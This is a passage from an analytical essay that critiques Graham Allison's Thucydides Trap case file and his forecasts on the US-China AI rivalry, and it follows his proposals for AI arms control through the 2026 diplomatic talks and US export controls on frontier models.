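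| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman-Hapsburg wars |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch Wars |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Several wars, including the Seven Years' War |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars |
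| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Crimean War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | **No war** |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | World War I |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | World War II |
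| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | World War II |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | **No war** |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | **No war** |

The four peaceful cases had little in common. Spain and Portugal divided the New World between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. Neither could easily afford another war, and both monarchs feared excommunication by the pope, who had arbitrated the dispute. Britain gave way to the United States in nearly every quarrel in the Western Hemisphere, from Venezuela to Alaska, because it faced more serious threats closer to home. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy called preparing for a war with the United States "an utter waste of time", since Britain was bound to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union, under the threat of nuclear destruction, competed by almost every means except direct combat. Germany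 reassured its neighbors after reunification by tying its economy to theirs and not building armed forces to match its wealth, while American troops remained in Europe.

Allison concludes that peace is possible, so leaders who end up at war cannot claim that history made it inevitable. He also concludes that peace would require hard changes. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2017), he said that both countries would have to make "painful adaptations and adjustments", starting with American policy on the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula. He took from Britain's example the need to separate vital interests from customary ones. He also drew rules of caution from the Cold War, such as avoiding surprises in the other side's sphere of influence and keeping a secure line open between leaders.

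He has been less definite about strategy. In 2015 he said policymakers needed "a long pause for reflection" more than a new plan. The book considers several options, from accommodating China to undermining its government. By 2020 he had nine possible "avenues of escape" but was not ready to embrace any of them.

### Which cases count?

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team searched well-known histories and studies of great-power conflict for rivalries that fitted its definition, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They acknowledged that there is no agreed measure of national power.

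They also argued that selection bias could not arise, because they had included every case instead of drawing a sample. That argument holds only if the list is complete, and the team was already considering 14 more candidates, some of them rivalries between lesser powers. Seven of the 14 ended in war, so adding them all would lower the share of wars from 75 to 63 percent. The sources may also have biased the original list toward conflict. Books such as A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* dwell on rivalries that led to crises and wars, and historians have less to write about a power shift that alarmed nobody.

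The political scientist Steve Chan has pressed this objection hardest. In *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, he asked why the list includes Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, or Japan's earlier overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Counting these seven pairs as separate cases would bring the total to 12 wars in 23 cases, or 52 percent. Chan wrongly said that the list omits the Crimean War, but this error does not affect his main point.

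Allison's general reply to complaints about missing cases is that the case file is open and "the more cases the better". He could add that overtaking a country is different from displacing it, because France had no dominant position to lose when China's economy passed it. But it is hard to see how that argument would exclude China's overtaking of Japan, once Asia's leading economy, but keep Germany's peaceful rise on the list.

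In Jackson's roundtable *Is War with China Coming?*, Rosemary Foot, an Oxford scholar of international relations, pointed out another omitted case, Japan. It became the world's second-largest economy and seemed to threaten American primacy from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, 68 percent of Americans considered Japan's economic threat greater than the Soviet military threat. The American and Japanese governments responded by reviewing their defense policies and, in 1997, agreeing on closer military cooperation. Japan was an ally under American protection, so the case may have little bearing on China, but the same is true of Germany's relations with Britain and France.

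### Who was rising, and who attacked?

Arthur Waldron, a historian of China, rejected the whole idea in a 2017 review, *There is no Thucydides Trap*. He relied on the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, who had argued that Sparta did not want the war. Its king, Archidamus, spoke against fighting, Corinth goaded the Spartans into it, and Athens refused even to lift its trade embargo on the small state of Megara. He added that in modern cases the rising power has usually struck first, as Japan did against Russia in 1904 and against the United States in 1941.

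Allison's "Seven Straw Men", a list of replies to critics, addresses objections to the 2015 essay, but several of the replies apply here. He wrote that Thucydides meant "inevitable" as hyperbole, and he agreed that events are always more complicated than a summary. His account includes Corinth's role. His definition also does not require the ruling power to attack. In the case file, for example, Japan bombed Pearl Harbor because an American oil embargo had convinced its leaders that they were being strangled. Waldron's examples are therefore evidence against a narrower theory, in which the established power starts a preventive war.

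Allison's thesis is hard to test because it is so flexible. He allows either side to start the war, and he says the danger exists while one power is catching up, when the two are level, and after one has overtaken the other. Nearly all wars between great powers would fit that description, and no single year of peace could count as evidence against it.

World War I shows that the labels "rising" and "ruling" are open to dispute. Allison treats the war mainly as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain. But many historians emphasize Germany's fear of Russia, which would make Germany the established power and Russia the rising one. The case file includes both rivalries in its account of the war. The United States had also overtaken Britain economically by the 1870s, so Britain was arguably no longer the leading power for Germany to displace.

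Hal Brands and Michael Beckley proposed a different mechanism in 2021. They argued that a rising country has good reason to wait while it is still gaining ground, and is most dangerous when its rise stalls and it fears that its chance is slipping away. They explained the Russo-Japanese War, World War I and the Pacific War this way. The difference matters because China's economy, at market exchange rates, fell from about 75 percent of the size of America's in 2021 to about 64 percent in 2024. Allison had named a Chinese slowdown as one way he might be wrong, though he thought it unwise to base a strategy on one. If Brands and Beckley are right, a slowdown would increase the danger.

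### What twelve in sixteen can show

In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania criticized Allison's count on statistical grounds, citing unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. Allison replied "Agreed" to the charge that his data set is too small for statistical work. He says he uses it to illuminate a phenomenon. Yet in the 2015 essay he wrote that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not", which is a statistical inference from the same data set.

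Even if the 16 cases were independent and well chosen, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying chance of war would run from about 51 to 90 percent. They are not independent, since World War II appears twice and several Hapsburg wars overlapped. The cases also vary greatly in length. The Ottoman-Hapsburg case runs from 1526 to 1699, and few neighboring empires of that period would have stayed at peace for 170 years. Because the count ignores how long each case lasted, it cannot be used to estimate the chance of war in any particular decade.

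The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. To show that power shifts make war more likely, Allison would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. If they fought about three-quarters of the time anyway, the shifts would not have raised the risk. His team reported that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met its criteria. Most wars evidently have other causes, although the six include both world wars.

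Political scientists had been studying this question for decades as power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), which discusses Chan's later book on the subject, some reviewers came close to accusing Allison of repackaging power transition theory. Allison has answered that the name "Thucydides's Trap" should make it obvious that he does not claim the idea is original.

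Allison's case file is more useful for raising questions about how particular rivalries went wrong or were kept under control. Chan and Allison agree that leaders' choices matter, but Chan also worries that repeated talk of a dangerous transition could become self-fulfilling if officials in Washington or Beijing act on it.

### Do nuclear weapons change the odds?

Both post-1945 rivalries in the file ended without war. If the four peaceful outcomes had been distributed at random among the 16 cases, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of both being peaceful. The 14 candidate cases show a similar pattern.

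| When the rivalry took place | Original cases | Candidate cases | Combined share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 12 wars in 14 | 6 wars in 9 | 78% |
| After 1945 | 0 wars in 2 | 1 war in 5 | 14% |

Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but American alliances and the large increase in trade over the same period are other possible explanations. Only two of the seven later rivalries were between nuclear-armed opponents: the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, but on too small a scale to count as a war. At the least, a 75 percent rate drawn mostly from the era of sailing ships and cavalry is a poor starting point for estimating the risk today.

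Allison accepts much of this. He argues in the book that mutual assured destruction makes all-out war madness, but that leaders must still be willing to run some risk of it, or a bolder opponent could force them to give way on everything. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests how large that risk can become.

Taiwan is the most likely place for such a test. China regards the island as part of its territory and has made clear it would fight to prevent the island's permanent separation. Allison cited a report that the United States had lost all of the last 18 Pentagon war games over the Taiwan Strait. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy who reviewed the book for NDU Press (2017), also thought the risk depended on how specific disputes developed, including how far China pushed in the South China Sea and whether Taiwan formally declared independence.

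### Xi, Trump and the "summit year"

Xi Jinping has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for more than a decade, usually to argue that the trap is avoidable. In Seattle in 2015 he said that there was no such thing, but that major countries might create such traps for themselves through "strategic miscalculation". In 2024 he told President Joe Biden that the trap was not historically inevitable and that attempts to contain China would fail.

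Xi returned to the Thucydides Trap twice with President Donald Trump in 2026. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (2026), reported that in Beijing in May he asked whether the two countries could get past the trap and create a new model for relations between great powers. At the White House on September 24, he called for regular talks between their armed forces and better ways of communicating in a crisis. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considered one line from the arrival ceremony the most important of the visit: "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." The summit produced no breakthrough on trade, artificial intelligence or geopolitical influence.

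The phrase suits Beijing because it presents China as the natural successor to a declining power and implies that peace depends on American restraint. Ryan Swan, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, saw Xi's use of it as part of an effort to portray China as a responsible great power. Waldron had feared that Allison's argument would encourage appeasement. Allison does not go that far, since he also recommends deterrence and has not settled on accommodation.

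Allison was optimistic about US-China relations in the summer of 2026. At a dinner in Dalian on June 23, he described them as "improving" and "stabilizing", according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2026). He expected Trump and Xi to meet four times during the year, a "summit year" in which they would begin to redefine the relationship. Later that week he toured an exhibition in Beijing on friendship between the two peoples. *Harvard dean pushes to strengthen Sino-US ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted him as calling a stable and improving relationship "good news for all of us". The remark fits his long-standing advice to both governments, but it was also useful publicity for his hosts.

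A proposed fourth US-China communiqué has drawn criticism from Taiwan. Washington and Beijing issued the first three in 1972, 1979 and 1982, and Taiwan was not a party to any of them. In those documents the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China and said it intended to reduce arms sales to the island gradually. A new text could go further on either point. Such concessions might ease the rivalry between the United States and China, as Britain's concessions to the United States eased theirs, but Taiwan would suffer much of the harm.

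## How Allison came to write on artificial intelligence

In 2019, two years after *Destined for War*, Allison published *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. The essay applied the book's picture of a rising China and a ruling United States to artificial intelligence. Allison wrote as "we" because he had worked with a technology leader who asked for anonymity. In August 2020, the Belfer Center published a lightly revised version, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as co-author.

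It seems almost certain that Schmidt was the unnamed collaborator. If so, readers in 2019 lacked useful information, because the essay quotes him as an outside authority and offers its advice to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had just created and which Schmidt chaired.

### The 2019 forecast

Allison and Schmidt argued that China had become a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military AI. They grouped their evidence under six headings: consumer products, financial markets, research papers and patents, international competitions, talent, and the laws and attitudes that affect companies. Chinese firms led in mobile payments, facial recognition, speech recognition and commercial drones. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, compared with 116 in the United States. It also graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year,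 compared with 65,000 in the United States.

Their "best judgment" was that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and China would then quickly pass it. They thought China would have the advantage if the next decade mainly brought new applications of existing methods, because it had more data and more people to clean it. Breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning would instead favor the United States, which employed half of the leading researchers and could recruit from the whole world. They also expected America to stay ahead in advanced semiconductors for ten years, but gave this too little weight because they thought that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power".

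They believed the Chinese Communist Party had a special reason to want AI, which could help it watch and manage 1.4 billion people. They were glad that the United States did not compete in this part of the race.

Near the end of the essay, Allison and Schmidt asked whether the two countries had reached a second "Stimson moment". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war in 1945, had proposed approaching the Soviet Union about joint control of the atomic bomb before an arms race began. That effort failed, and Allison and Schmidt thought a similar one for military AI might fail too, but they wanted governments to explore it. They also looked for but could not find an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction, a point at which neither side would gain anything from further competition.

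### "The Great Tech Rivalry"

In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) updated the comparison and extended it to five other technologies, including semiconductors and biotechnology. They again called China a full-spectrum peer in AI and wrote that it had already overtaken the United States in many of the individual races. Several of their own figures are less one-sided than these claims.

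| Indicator | 2019 essay | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms among the 20 most valuable internet companies | 9 | 7 |
| Top ten AI startups | 5 American, 5 Chinese | 7 American, 3 Chinese |
| Chinese mobile payments for every dollar Americans spend | $50 | $150 |
| Deep learning patent publications, China to United States | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics | China 84, United States 52 | China 88, United States 55 |

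Both financial indicators had moved toward the United States, yet the report, like the essay, introduces them by saying that financial markets "reflect these realities" of Chinese strength. Mobile payments had moved strongly toward China, but they are a poor measure of AI, since Chinese consumers adopted them partly because few had credit cards. Both works also say that Chinese startups received five of every ten venture capital dollars invested in AI in 2018 and American firms four, but the article the report cites for this appeared in February 2018 and was about 2017.

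The sources are also less independent than they look. The report attributes its main finding on AI to Schmidt, and its first reference for that finding is the essay Schmidt wrote with Allison. Schmidt was also one of the report's outside reviewers, and the report cites the conclusions of the commission he chaired. The finding could still be correct, but its support is closer to one well-informed opinion than to agreement among several.

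### Kissinger's question

Henry Kissinger had drawn Allison into the subject. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Allison (2023) recalls telling him that AI was "a bridge too far" for two people without technical training. Kissinger insisted, and Schmidt tutored them both. From about 2021, Kissinger and Allison chaired a small seminar on whether and how governments could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI. Its members included Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

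The main public result was an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, began with what the United States and the Soviet Union had discovered they shared, even while each was trying to defeat the other:

- Both preferred a world with two nuclear powers to a world with many. They therefore worked together to stop the bomb from spreading, chiefly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.
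- Each was in danger if terrorists or rogue officers seized the other's weapons. They therefore told each other how they kept their arsenals secure.
- Under mutual assured destruction, both had reason to avoid confrontations that could lead to war. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defenses and missile launchers, and later treaties cut the number of launchers.

Some of this cooperation came before mutual assured destruction, while both sides were still seeking superiority. They tacitly allowed each other's surveillance and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This partly answers the worry of 2019, since it suggests that rivals can agree on some things without first reaching a stalemate.

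Kissinger and Allison then named three differences between the technologies. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and those companies will give too little weight to the national interest when they compete. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas AI is digital and its development is hard to observe. Arms control took decades, and AI is moving too fast for such long negotiations. Kissinger and Allison wanted limits in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

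### Pause, abolition and world government

They rejected three proposals: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause; the abolition of AI, which they attributed to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky; and control by a global body, which they attributed to the psychologist Gary Marcus. They thought all three repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear era. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own all atomic weapons. The Soviet Union refused and had its own bomb three years later. Even Britain and France, though under American protection, built their own. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

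This argument is persuasive against abolition but weaker against a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in November 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. None surrendered sovereignty, and a treaty banning most tests followed in 1963. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviets broke the pause when it suited them, but it is closer than Baruch's plan to what Musk and others had asked for.

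The treatment of Marcus is harder to defend. He had proposed an international AI agency supported by governments and companies, and had not asked states to hand over their technology. Kissinger and Allison themselves ended by recommending an international agency "comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency", which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

That agency was the last step of their plan. AI companies would first set up groups to study the wider consequences of their work. The president and Congress would appoint a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. President Biden and Xi Jinping would meet privately to discuss how they judged the risks, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they kept their own companies from exporting dangers. American and Chinese scientists would advise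 them, and formal negotiations would come later.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in June 2023 that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI. They were responding to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had supported an AI agency like the IAEA. Their argument is also directly relevant to the agency that Kissinger and Allison proposed four months later.

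Kissinger and Allison had conceded most of the objection's premises. They wrote that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that AI is difficult to observe. If so, limits on AI should be rare, and they don't explain what inspectors would inspect. The best candidate is probably the advanced chips that companies use to train large models, because chips are physical and come from few factories. Their role would be like that of enriched uranium in Allison's work on nuclear terrorism. The objection is therefore serious for a treaty or an inspectorate, but weak against the more modest proposal that two rivals tell each other about accidents and safety methods.

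Allison moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. In 2023 he and Kissinger called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant" as the similarities. A year later he considered the differences "more salient".

### From San Francisco to Aspen

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to Allison, they agreed to set up a working group on the dangers and opportunities of AI, which gave Kissinger "some satisfaction" shortly before his death. Allison does not claim that the article caused this, and a meeting at that month's Asia-Pacific summit had been widely expected. Less came of the agreement than his account suggests. Officials from the two governments held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

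Allison wrote *The National Insecurity of AI* in 2024, after a workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials and business leaders. He wrote that nobody knew how likely the worst outcomes were or what to do about them. These outcomes included AI-assisted bioweapons and a system that threatened human survival. He reported near-unanimity among American security experts that the United States must stay ahead. Many of them also thought it pointless to talk to China, but Allison disagreed. His best example was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Once the United States had developed such locks, it was safer if the Soviets had them too.

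Some of those most worried about AI wanted Washington to nationalize the leading companies. Allison called this "sheer fantasy", because Americans trusted their government less than they had in 1945 and because politicians depended on wealthy donors. He also predicted that, without "a major catastrophic failure", the government would be no more successful at limiting AI over the coming decade than it had been with social media.

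### The forecasts in 2026

On October 5, 2026, Allison moderated a Harvard forum on the AI race. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari agreed that the United States led in the most advanced models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Bajraktari led the staff of Schmidt's commission and now runs a think tank that Schmidt founded, so his view comes from the same circle as the original forecast.

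The first half of that forecast was right, since the American lead lasted the five years and was narrow at the end. The second half has not come true. China should have moved ahead soon after the end of 2024, or soon after August 2025 counting from the revised version, but it was still behind in October 2026. "Quickly thereafter" is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong on a particular date, and China could still close a gap of six months.

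Allison and Schmidt could reply that the trajectory changed because Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Sullivan's figures support them. He credited the lead largely to chips and said that China makes only about 4 percent as many as the American company Nvidia, although smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. But this reply would weaken their claim that brainpower matters more than computing power. And if China's effective share can be ten times what its own production suggests, a treaty based on counting chips would be hard to verify.

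Their conditional forecast has been more accurate. They had said that American companies would lead if there was a breakthrough, and American companies did lead the one that came in the following years, in large language models. As the two men also expected, China has been strongest at spreading the technology cheaply. Bajraktari compared China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with its earlier success in solar panels and drones.

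Allison's prediction about government has proved less accurate. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and forced the company to withdraw both from public use until July. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and waited for official approval before launching it broadly.

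In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing in all but name. The center is a progressive think tank and a frequent opponent of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its description. The administration finished the framework in August and did not publish it. In a later article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

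Washington did all this in response to a demonstration of what a model could do, without the catastrophe Allison had thought necessary. He was right that the government would not nationalize the companies, and controls on release do not stop a company from training a stronger model. Still, no social media company has had to withdraw its main product for weeks on a department's order. The new system also resembles the pre-release testing that he and Kissinger recommended, except that they wanted a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders to propose the rules.

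### Arms control with China

The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which makes it a new format for talks that had begun in Geneva. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the leaders settled on the term "super intelligence".

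Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

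This is close to what Kissinger and Allison proposed for the early stages. The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline, and sharing test methods resembles sharing the design of a lock. The arrangement isn't yet arms control, because neither country has accepted any limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. Because the talks grew out of trade negotiations, either side may be tempted to trade safety measures for chips.

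The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued against restraint in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI and use it for authoritarian control. He recommended the strategy he credited to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose." Andreessen wrote before *The Path to AI Arms Control* and did not address Allison. Reagan's example also supports Allison's recommendation to compete and negotiate at the same time, since Reagan signed the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.

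Sullivan's doubt is more practical. He told the Harvard forum that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. The Crimson does not report him criticizing Allison's proposals, and he shares their premise. His doubt is about timing, and Kissinger and Allison had themselves said that AI was moving too fast for long negotiations.

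China's open-weight models raise a further difficulty. The Soviet Union and the United States could cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons because both wanted to keep them scarce. Chinese companies and some American ones are giving capable models away, and no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Chinese government may come to see these releases as dangerous if the models become powerful enough to threaten its control, but so far it has had commercial and diplomatic reasons to encourage them.
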